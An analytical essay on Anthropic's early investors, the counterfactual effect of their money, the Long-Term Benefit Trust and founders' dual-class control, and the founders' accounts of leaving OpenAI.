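A start-up raises money in stages, and each stage pays for the results that persuade the next investors. In early 2021 Anthropic had no product and no revenue. The Series A let it hire people and publish research, and it raised the Series B to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure". By the time Google invested in early 2023, Anthropic had a working model and a research record. Losing the first $704 million would have done more than make the company 0.5% smaller, and might have delayed its reaching the frontier by a year or two or prevented it altogether.

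Early investors also got far more of the company for their money. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) reports that Bankman-Fried invested at a valuation of $3.4 billion, at which $500 million would buy about 15%. By February 2024 the stake was 7.84%, presumably because Anthropic had issued new shares to later investors. At the $1.3 trillion that Bhuiyan reported for the company's first day of trading, $500 million would buy about 0.04%. The founders gave up so much ownership in 2022 because few people would then pay more, and the low price is some evidence that money was scarce.

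One weakness of the staging argument is that later investors may have been betting mainly on the people. In May 2023 Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital led Anthropic's $450 million Series C, whose other investors included Google and Salesforce's venture arm. She told Forbes that the investment took a lot of faith, but that these were the people who had made GPT-3. The team had earned that reputation at OpenAI, before Tallinn or FTX invested in Anthropic. If so, the early rounds mattered less for the results they funded than for keeping those people together in one company for two years.

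### Whether other money was available

The early investments added to competitive pressure only if they were hard to replace. If venture capitalists were waiting to fund Anthropic, Tallinn and Moskovitz changed who owned the company but had little effect on whether it existed. The people who were there disagree about how easily their money could have been replaced.

Tallinn thinks the money was easy to replace. In a 2025 online exchange with a critic of his investment, he wrote that "prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds" and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. When the critic suggested that the founders would have had a harder time without him and Moskovitz, Tallinn answered that they could certainly have raised an equivalent sum, perhaps on better terms. He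 said they chose their early investors because they did not want the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in the early strategy. He granted that pointing to investors who shared their concerns might have helped them recruit, but he was unsure.

Anjney Midha, a venture investor and early backer of Anthropic, said in an April 2026 interview that he had introduced the founders to 22 venture firms and that 21 had declined (20VC, *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic*, 2026). According to Podcast Digest's summary of the interview, *The Early Days of Anthropic*, most of those firms asked what GPT-3 was, and the founders cut their fundraising target from $500 million to $100 million. In another interview, with the podcast Latent Space, Midha recalled that some investors refused because they had already backed OpenAI. He thought the difficulty of raising money had done Anthropic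 good, because a company short of money has to decide what matters most.

Bankman-Fried did not invest in Anthropic until the Series B, as Tallinn has pointed out, and Amazon's $4 billion came in 2023. Yet the summary of Midha's story lists both among the few who understood the company and so rescued its first round. Either Midha or whoever wrote the summary merged events from several years. This makes the details less reliable, but not the basic claim that most of the firms refused, which 20VC used to advertise the episode.

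Daniela Amodei told Forbes that in 2021 AI "was not viewed as this supersexy, exciting thing" to invest in. Forbes also reported that most traditional venture firms stayed away even after ChatGPT appeared, because by then Anthropic looked like an also-ran.

All three witnesses have reasons to prefer their own version. If the money was easy to replace, Tallinn bears little blame for adding a competitor, though he also gets little credit for a company he has called the most safety-conscious of the labs. Midha's foresight looks better the more people turned the founders down, and company founders enjoy telling stories about early rejection. Still, Midha was describing 22 introductions he took part in and their results, while Tallinn was estimating what strangers would have done. Midha's account is also hard to reconcile with Tallinn's theory of the founders' motives, because people who wanted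 to keep venture capital at a distance probably wouldn't have let someone introduce them to 22 venture firms.

Tallinn may still have been right about the Series A. A company needs only one or two willing investors, and a few rich individuals could have supplied $124 million. Schmidt took part without belonging to the safety community, and others like him might have paid more. Midha's account suggests that the founders could have raised around $100 million once they lowered their target, though some of the people who made that possible were close to effective altruism.

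The Series B would have been much harder to replace. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, Anthropic had 40 employees and no product on sale. According to Midha, the founders had tried and failed to raise $500 million a year earlier. FTX supplied exactly that sum without asking for voting rights. Perhaps Google or another technology company would have stepped in, as Google did the following year, but it might have wanted more control. Without FTX, Anthropic would most likely still have existed but had much less computing power in 2022. It would then have raised serious money in 2023, when investors were eager to own part of an AI company, and started further behind OpenAI. FTX's $500 million therefore mattered most, although FTX invested later than Tallinn and Moskovitz and soon collapsed.

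### Tallinn's reasons and his doubts

In March 2009, Tallinn spent four hours in an airport restaurant in San Francisco with Eliezer Yudkowsky and left persuaded that AI could threaten humanity. He then invested in AI companies, including DeepMind, where he joined the board. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He hoped that companies would behave better if their owners worried about safety.

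Tallinn had met Dario Amodei through Yudkowsky's research institute, and later saw him regularly at OpenAI. He offered to fund safety research there but ended up giving OpenAI nothing. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately. Tallinn thought it was good to have a company focused on safety, but also that "this is proliferation", because another developer might speed up the others. He led Anthropic's first funding round despite this concern.

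Tallinn turned down a seat on the board and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who he thought would represent his concerns well. Around the time he invested, he also spoke to Yudkowsky and to Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute. He later wrote that the risk of seeming to endorse the company had made him hesitate.

By the spring of 2023, Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause new research for six months, and Anthropic had not signed. Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was far more careful than the other labs he had seen, but he was "not sure if anyone should be" working on dangerous systems. He now wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train a model.

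Tallinn's investment in Anthropic could displace careless money but not take it out of the AI race, because a venture firm that loses its place in one company can invest in a rival. This is true whatever Anthropic later did. If other investors were ready to fund Anthropic, as Tallinn believes, his investment freed their money for other companies and slightly increased the total available for AI. If they weren't ready, he helped create a competitor that would otherwise have started smaller or later. He may have improved the company in either case.

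In 2025, Tallinn's case for investing relied less on influence over Anthropic than on what he could do with the profits. His policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he thought Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute followed similar policies. Moskovitz's reasons are less well documented. The same critic has written that Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, advised Moskovitz to invest.

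The policy works as a hedge because the shares gain the most value if AI progresses quickly, which is also when safety research is most urgent. If progress is slow, the lower returns matter less because there is less need for that research. Tallinn gave this as one of his reasons, and another was that he donates more when he is richer.

The investment is worthwhile if *G* is greater than *p* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that Anthropic's start depended on the investor's money, *H* is the harm the company does by adding to the race minus any good it does, and *G* is the good that the investor's later grants achieve. Tallinn thinks *p* is close to zero, so even modest grants would justify the investment. A critic could disagree by believing that *p* and *H* are both large and that the grants do little to offset the harm. Nobody has measured any of the three quantities, and *H* may be negative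 if Anthropic makes AI development safer. Tallinn admitted that not knowing whether an action helps or harms is a recurring problem in his grant-making too.

He also admitted that the criticism was fair from one point of view. A single investor may reason that refusing would change nothing because someone else would invest. But if every investor who worries about AI reasons this way, together they may supply a whole round that would not have happened without them. Tallinn connected this with functional decision theory, under which a person should decide as though choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. *p* is higher for such a group than for any one member, because all of them would withdraw at once. Midha's evidence is relevant here because it concerns what investors outside the community would have done, and nearly all the ones he approached refused. Tallinn still could not imagine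 an obviously better world in which he had declined.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing LessWrong contributor, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. Tallinn cited him as someone who had acted on the decision-theoretic argument, but Dai replied that he had not. He doubted that one person's choice is linked in that way to the choices of others, since people differ so much in how they reason and what they think about risk. He declined because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he judged would increase the risk of catastrophe. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour by owning part of it.

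Dai's worry about bias also applies to the hedge, because an investor who plans to give away his profits still benefits when the company grows, and may find it harder to criticise the company in public. The critic proposed that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers thinking of joining would know what to watch for. Tallinn did not commit to this. He said that investors rarely consider whether a start-up might do more harm than good, and thought this was the main reason many of them dismiss the risks of AI.

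The policy also had a practical weakness, which Tallinn acknowledged. He could not easily sell shares in a private company, so if AI advanced very quickly, he might still hold them when the money was needed. By the critic's count, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes many of his grants, gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said those figures omit about half of his giving.

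### What the stakes and promises are worth

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its early backers can expect to be able to sell their holdings. Nobody can work out from the funding announcements what Tallinn's or Moskovitz's holdings are worth, because Anthropic did not disclose how many shares each bought.

If FTX's creditors had kept its 7.84% stake and later share issues had halved it, as earlier ones did, the remaining 3.92% would have been worth about $51 billion at a company valuation of $1.3 trillion, nearly 40 times what FTX received in 2024. The sale helped to repay FTX's customers, who FTX had forecast would recover between 118% and 142% of what their claims were worth when it went bankrupt. It also meant that none of the later gains on the largest early investment went to people who had planned to spend them on AI safety.

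The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth and are now the largest potential source of such money. Lichtenberg found that each holds about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, or $139 billion for all seven. Eighty percent of that is about $112 billion, some 2,700 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2024. The value will change with the share price, and the founders could not sell that many shares quickly without lowering it.

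A promise of this kind is hard to enforce. American courts sometimes hold donors to a pledge, usually when a particular charity has relied on it, for example by starting a building. The founders promised a percentage but named no recipient who could sue them. An irrevocable transfer to a foundation or charitable fund would bind them. The promise also doesn't commit them to AI safety, and Dario Amodei's first recorded gifts paid for vaccines. Giving away shares could also reduce the founders' say in the company.

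## Charter, trust and prospectus documents on who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their shares and still control the shareholder vote. According to the prospectus for its November 2026 listing, an entity the seven co-founders jointly own would receive a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote just before the sale closed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that a founder who gave away 98% of his stock would keep his say over that vote.

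However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, has the power to choose most of the directors. Anthropic usually cites the Trust when asked what would stop it from putting profit ahead of safety. The safety community's influence should also be easier to trace in the Trust than in most parts of the company, because the trustees' names are public and their powers are written down.

### How the Trust works

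In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also weigh its public purpose and the interests of others it materially affects. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that Anthropic's charter lets the directors decide entirely for themselves how much weight to give each. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The public can't sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting its interests, because the directors owe the public no legal duty.

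Anthropic thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because the directors of such a company may weigh the costs it imposes on the public but have no particular incentive to do so. When it announced the Trust in September 2023, it argued that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs it imposes on them, but the general public cannot. Ordinary corporate governance therefore serves the public worse as those costs grow, and Anthropic expected the costs from AI to be very large.

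The Series A documents of 2021, from the company's first months, already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which would elect its first director in 2023. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other early investors therefore bought their shares on terms that would let a body of outsiders choose directors. In 2023, after its Series C, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which it issued only to the Trust. It also added a board seat for a director elected by the Series C and later investors.

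Class T stock pays no dividends. It gives the trustees the right to elect and remove directors, and Anthropic phased that right in:

- **At first** the Trust could elect one of five directors.
- **From May 2026, or once Anthropic had raised $5 billion,** it could elect two.
- **From May 2027, or once Anthropic had raised $6 billion,** it could elect three.

Anthropic raised the required money long before the scheduled dates, so the Trust gained the right to a majority of the board in November 2024. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven seats and gave the Trust four of them.

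The Trust's other powers are modest. Anthropic must give it a few days' notice of certain major steps, such as a transfer of most of the voting stock, but the trustees cannot veto a merger or a sale. They may request any information they reasonably need for the Trust's purpose, though the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive.

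Most trusts have named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust instead serves a purpose, the same one as the company's, so someone else must be able to enforce it. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that right belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Those stockholders could sue if they lost money because the trustees favoured the public too much, but nobody outside the company and its investors could sue if the trustees favoured profit too much.

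Those three lawyers had helped design the Trust. John Morley teaches at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which also represented Anthropic in its share offering. Noah Feldman and Seth Berman, of Harvard Law School and the consultancy Ethical Compass Advisors, worked on it too. None of the five has a recorded tie to effective altruism or the rationalists. People in the safety community wanted such a body, accepted it as investors and then supplied its first members.

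### Who can change it

Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment and left a way to undo it. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, a provision that Anthropic calls a "failsafe" and that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". The company did not publish the size of the majority. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* supplied some figures from the charter, which the newsletter's author had obtained from the State of Delaware. Either of two conditions was enough:

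| Condition | Until November 2025 | After November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote of all the voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| Separate votes of three groups | A majority of the founders' common stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

These figures exclude the Trust's own stock and non-voting stock. The second condition gave Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other first investors a say far larger than their share of the company, because meeting it required at least half of the Series A stock. But a large enough single vote could bypass them.

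Changing these parts of the charter also requires approval from 75% of the directors. On a seven-member board that means six, so at least three of the Trust's four directors would have to vote to reduce the Trust's power. If the charter were the only document, this would protect the Trust's power strongly.

The trust agreement, the contract that sets up the Trust, is a separate document, and Anthropic had not published it by early October 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) read the charter as amended in September 2026 and found nothing that would let other shareholders override the Trust. Any such mechanism must therefore be in the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues wrote that the two documents use the same amendment procedures, so the same percentages probably applied to both. It is much less clear that directors must also approve changes to the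 trust agreement. If their approval is not required, stockholders could replace the trustees without amending the charter.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. In the table, "None named" means the same as it did for the founders.

| Trustee | Served | Position when appointed | Tie to the safety community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Since September 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell |
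| Kanika Bahl | September 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | GiveWell recommended its deworming programme for years |
| Zach Robinson | September 2023 to January 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Effective Ventures housed several of effective altruism's main institutions |
| Jason Matheny | September to December 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | Founded a security think tank with Open Philanthropy's money |
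| Paul Christiano | September 2023 to April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | AI safety researcher; former adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Richard Fontaine | Since June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | None named |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Former justice of the California Supreme Court | None named |
| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Endorsed a book by Yudkowsky and Soares |
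| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Harvard physicist | None named |

All five original trustees had some tie to the community, but only Matheny and Christiano specialised in the dangers of AI. Shah and Bahl came from global health and development, and Robinson ran an organisation at the centre of effective altruism.

None of the trustees held shares in Anthropic, but several knew the people they were supposed to check. Christiano had shared a house with Dario Amodei. Shah had worked at GiveWell, which Amodei's brother-in-law Karnofsky co-founded. The Trust's rules protect the trustees' financial independence better than any other kind.

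Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead AI safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. No one has reported that either left over a disagreement. No one replaced either of them until Fontaine joined in June 2025. The Trust has not had five trustees at once since December 2023, three months after Anthropic announced the Trust.

Anthropic announced that Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026 as Bahl and Robinson left. He stepped down in August to become Anthropic's first global affairs officer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), so an announcement from July lists him as a trustee and reports from September do not. In late October, the trustees were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with one seat vacant, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds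 Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

Cuéllar's move shows a gap in the rules on trustees' independence. Trustees may not own shares, but they can go straight from overseeing the company to a senior job there. No one has suggested that Cuéllar had the job in mind while he was a trustee, but a trustee who hoped for such an offer would have a reason to stay on good terms with management.

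### The directors

In 2023 the AI safety community's clearest representative on the board was Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom Tallinn had recommended when declining a seat himself. The Trust was expected to elect a fifth director that autumn, but Anthropic did not announce the Trust's first choice, Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent, until May 2024. It also announced then that Muehlhauser was leaving to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, so the board still had four members.

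Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, had just criticized the Trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). In the comments, one reader suspected that Anthropic had timed the news to blunt the criticism. Stein-Perlman thought the timing was a coincidence and was more troubled that no one focused on safety had replaced Muehlhauser. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had given up a seat it could have filled again.

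The directors who followed came from business:

- **May 2025:** Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix.
- **February 2026:** Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors.
- **April 2026:** Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis.

With Narasimhan's arrival, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust were a majority of the board.

Whether the Trust has chosen a majority of the board depends on how one counts. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are three of its directors, and a majority of seven is four. Anthropic did not announce Liddell as the Trust's choice. Fried and Reiter put him in a seat that the common stockholders fill, and counted Daniela Amodei as the Trust's fourth director. Stein-Perlman explains that she had held a stockholders' seat that passed to the Trust in November 2024, and that the trustees left her in it. If so, the Trust's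 first majority included the company's president. By October 2026, loops had concluded by elimination that Liddell held one of the Trust's seats and Amodei was back in a stockholders' seat.

The majority lasted just over five weeks on either count. Kreps resigned on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors in the Trust's seats and three others, and under the charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by naming a fourth director. They left the seat empty for more than four months while the company prepared to list, so they were either in no hurry or content with how management was running things.

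### The founders' share and the employees' vote

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 set out five classes of stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from the following week, kept the same structure.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
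| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

The founders' 50.1% applies to most stockholder votes, including the election of directors outside the Trust's seats. Selling more Class A shares does not dilute it. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders own about 10% of the company, so their share of the vote is about five times their share of the ownership, before counting the votes on their own Class A shares. Stock exchange rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the usual requirements for independent directors.

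A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, and if they cannot agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. A founder loses their place by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause, according to the Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days.

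*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' powers and the Trust's together as if they were percentages of one vote. The Trust fills four seats on the board, and the founders normally decide who fills the other three. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence decisions about Claude mainly through the directors they pick and the advice they give.

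Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote their Class E stock with them, but that neither group can do it alone. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to run it after that.

This changes who can disable the Trust. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, assumed that the danger to the trustees came from investors. Under the old structure, investors already needed the founders' help, or something close to it, because holders of just over 15% could block an 85% vote. Once the founders hold 50.1%, outside investors cannot reach even a simple majority without them. The new structure therefore reduces the risk to the trustees from outside investors and increases the risk from the managers they are supposed to check.

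If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei because they decided he was taking unacceptable risks, his fellow founders could ask the staff to help them override the Trust. Most employees own shares or hope to, and Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* arguing that staff with equity will come to care more about profit than about a social mission. But many of Anthropic's staff joined because of that mission, and some might side with the trustees. The founders would also need a majority among themselves. Even so, the Trust would have to persuade people inside the company, whatever its formal powers.

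### The charge that the Trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust and that Anthropic had kept the details secret. Amazon and Google might hold enough stock to do it. Even an unused power to remove the trustees could deter them from doing anything investors disliked. The only reason he could think of for Anthropic to withhold the trust agreement was that its terms were weak. He objected to the secrecy because outsiders could not judge an arrangement that the company kept citing in its own favour, and did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

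Later disclosures answered part of this. Brian Israel, a lawyer for Anthropic, said that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and could not count towards a supermajority. AI Lab Watch read the charter and found the percentages and the rule that 75% of the directors must agree, which Stein-Perlman considered slightly better than he had feared. He thought the thresholds were fairly low until November 2025. The Trust has since elected several directors, though the first came months late. No one could ever have abolished it on a whim.

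Other parts of the charge have held up. The trust agreement was still unpublished when loops asked for it in October 2026, as was a separate voting agreement that might limit how the trustees choose directors. The company and its stockholders still hold the enforcement right that puzzled Stein-Perlman. Companies routinely keep contracts private, so secrecy is usually weak evidence of bad terms, but it is stronger evidence here because Anthropic has an unusual incentive to show that the arrangement works.

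A commenter on the EA Forum version of the post thought that few boards are effective and that outsiders should assume this one isn't either until they see good evidence that it is. Another distinguished between a body that is weak by design and one that is weak in practice. The charter is mostly evidence about design, so learning about practice requires looking at what happened when similar bodies tried to use their powers.

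Fried and Reiter found only two earlier companies in which self-appointed guardians of a mission could override investors. In both cases the guardians hurt investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and in 2022 it gave the partner everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. At OpenAI, the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

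Two cases are a very small sample, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. But the OpenAI case is close to Anthropic's, and it suggests that a frontier lab's staff can defeat a board with full legal authority to act. Under the new share structure, Anthropic's employees can vote as well as threaten to leave.

Fried thinks the structure might last because of the failsafe. In an interview with Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, he said that guardians who can lose their positions will push in their preferred direction but "they can't go too far". He also stressed that no one had tested it. In his paper, he concedes that the same provision makes the trustees more likely to do too little. He and Reiter would not expect anyone to use the failsafe in an emergency that investors also recognised. The difficulty arises when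 the trustees see a danger and the stockholders see only an expensive delay.

There is little public evidence of how the Trust behaves. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2024, an employee had to report to the board and the Trust every quarter and point out any failures to follow the policy. Trustees reportedly favoured a limited rollout of the Mythos model, which Anthropic did restrict to selected organisations. If so, the company was consulting them on an important decision, but this does not show that they have power, because management wanted the restriction too. Only a disagreement between the trustees and the founders could show that, and none has become public.

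The Trust can explain little about competitive pressure before May 2024, when it elected its first director. It therefore had no part in founding the company, withholding Claude in 2022 or releasing it in March 2023, though it may have affected later releases. Even a strong Trust could restrain only one company, and Fried and Reiter expect rivals without such guardians to take any profitable business it gives up. They cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to relax a commitment to pause work on dangerous models. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if a competitor had released an equally capable model.

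### Specialists and public figures

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The October prospectus nonetheless described it as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine knows national security and public policy, Bernanke knows public policy, and Shah has long experience running charities. No trustee has had a career in AI safety since Christiano left in April 2024.

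Anthropic chose Bernanke for his knowledge of economics. Anthropic (2026) quoted Daniela Amodei on how he could help anticipate advanced AI's effects on workforces and economies. He led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, so he also has experience making large decisions quickly with poor information. In 2026, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought that foreign policy and economic disruption were now well represented, and loss of control over AI less so. The commenter also noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Everyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. The endorsement doesn't make up for a lack of technical training, but it suggests he has considered the danger.

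The change has probably made the trustees more independent of the founders. The first trustees came from the same small community as the Amodeis, so confronting them might have meant confronting friends. Bernanke and Fontaine owe nothing to that community, and Bernanke's reputation would survive a public quarrel with Anthropic. Stubbs's independence is less clear. The Harvard Crimson reports that, as a Harvard adviser on AI, he helped secure access to Claude and other models for the university's staff and students. That made him something like a customer, a much weaker tie than friendship or owning shares.

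The Trust has lost the ability to check technical claims for itself. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the Trust would focus mainly on extreme events, and gave the careful evaluation of future models for catastrophic risks as an example. Judging such an evaluation takes knowledge that an economist or a diplomat does not have. The trustees can ask the company for information, but they need to know what to ask for, and without a specialist they depend on explanations from the people whose work they are judging. Stubbs can read a statistical argument critically, which helps, and outside advisers would also help if the trustees hired some.

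The loss matters more than the gain for the job Anthropic gave the Trust, though one appointment could make up for most of it. The fifth seat was still empty in late October, and the four trustees could offer it to an AI safety researcher with no stake in any lab. They would first have to consult Dario Amodei.

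## The founders' accounts of why they started a competitor

In March 2022 Dario Amodei said the founders had left OpenAI wanting an organisation that "could make all its strategic decisions" around a single research bet. Their majority of the general vote secures that ability. Other accounts of the departure, including some of his own, give more weight to broken trust, rivalry and haste.

### The bet and the loss of trust

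In the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei recalled that the founders wanted to make a "focused research bet" in a small group that agreed on its direction. Her brother summed up the bet as "scaling plus safety". The group expected larger models to be a big part of the path to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and wanted safety research designed for that path. They had been making this bet inside OpenAI and came to prefer a company devoted entirely to it.

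Neither sibling criticised OpenAI's leaders in this explanation. They were speaking in a friendly setting, at an institute Tallinn had co-founded, and their year-old company had little to gain from a public quarrel with their former employer.

Dario Amodei was blunter by 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that OpenAI's leaders had largely accepted that scaling would work. But the founding group did not think those leaders took the need for care seriously, for reasons he declined to go into. In another interview, covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he said that he had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him decided on governance, safety studies and releases, and he had come to doubt their sincerity. He said that working for someone who is "not an honest person" means contributing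 to something bad. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was no point arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust, according to Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026).

The founders' public explanation therefore shifted from a research plan to a failure of trust. Rivalry may have influenced the later account, because by 2025 the two companies were competing for the same customers and staff. But there were signs of a wider dispute from the start. *Anthropic AI* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a *Financial Times* report from 28 May 2021, the day Anthropic announced its first funding. In it, two unnamed people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The OpenAI board's 2023 complaint about Altman's candour also supports the founders' charge, but it is not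 fully independent evidence, because some of the founders had complained to individual board members years earlier.

### Karen Hao's account

The journalist Karen Hao gives a less flattering account in her book *Empire of AI*. She spoke to OpenAI leaders and scientists for the book, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* (2025). In the chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), Hao writes that Amodei took the danger of AI devastating civilisation very seriously, so he saw Altman's habits, such as telling people what they wanted to hear, as a threat to humanity and not just ordinary executive manoeuvring.

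Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the company, reproduces long passages from other parts of the book in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025). According to one passage, the future founders believed that Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance while letting dissenters think they had a say. The Amodeis described his tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Dario Amodei first suggested leaving to Jared Kaplan, a close friend from graduate school who worked part time at OpenAI, and then to his sister, Jack Clark and a small group of others who shared his views on safety.

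The group decided that if they were going to leave, they had to leave immediately. Their research implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, so a new company would soon be unable to catch up. "So if we wanted to leave and do something, we're on a clock," one of them told Hao.

Hao accepts that the founders disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but she adds that the split "was also about power". Amodei wanted more control over AI so he could develop it according to his own values. In meetings at Anthropic he regularly used the phrases "unlike Sam" and "unlike OpenAI". Hao concludes that the two companies came to differ mainly in style.

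Hao heard about the remarks on gaslighting from unnamed people around the siblings, and the deadline comes from one unnamed participant. The claim about a desire for power is her own interpretation of the episode, and she quotes nobody on it. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has called her an unreliable source on the company but did not offer specific corrections.

A *Wall Street Journal* investigation in 2026 reached a similar view after interviews with current and former employees of both companies. According to SmarterX's *The Personal Feud Driving the AI Industry's Future*, the investigation traced the rivalry to a San Francisco group house in 2016 and found that personal grudges and power struggles counted as much as ideas about safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*, which appears to summarise the same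 reporting, says that Amodei lost trust in some of OpenAI's leaders in 2017 and 2018, fought over control of the language-model projects in the next year or so, and felt repeatedly sidelined in 2019 and 2020. If those dates are right, the Microsoft deal aggravated the quarrel but did not start it, and Amodei did his most important work at OpenAI for leaders he already partly distrusted.

The claim that the founders wanted power is harder to use against them than it seems. Anyone who thinks that decisions about AI could decide humanity's future, and that the people making them are dishonest, has a reason to want to make those decisions himself. An ambitious person would want the same thing. Anthropic's legal structure is consistent with either motive, since it gives power both to outside trustees and to the founders.

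The deadline bears more directly on competitive pressure. The rising cost of training would hardly have mattered if the founders had been leaving for a university or a small institute, but they expected to train models that could compete with OpenAI's, and they hurried because others were already scaling. Famous researchers, at least, may have had more time than the founders feared, since Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI years later and still founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence. But in 2020 the founders had no way to know that investors would become so generous.

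### What the group had done at OpenAI

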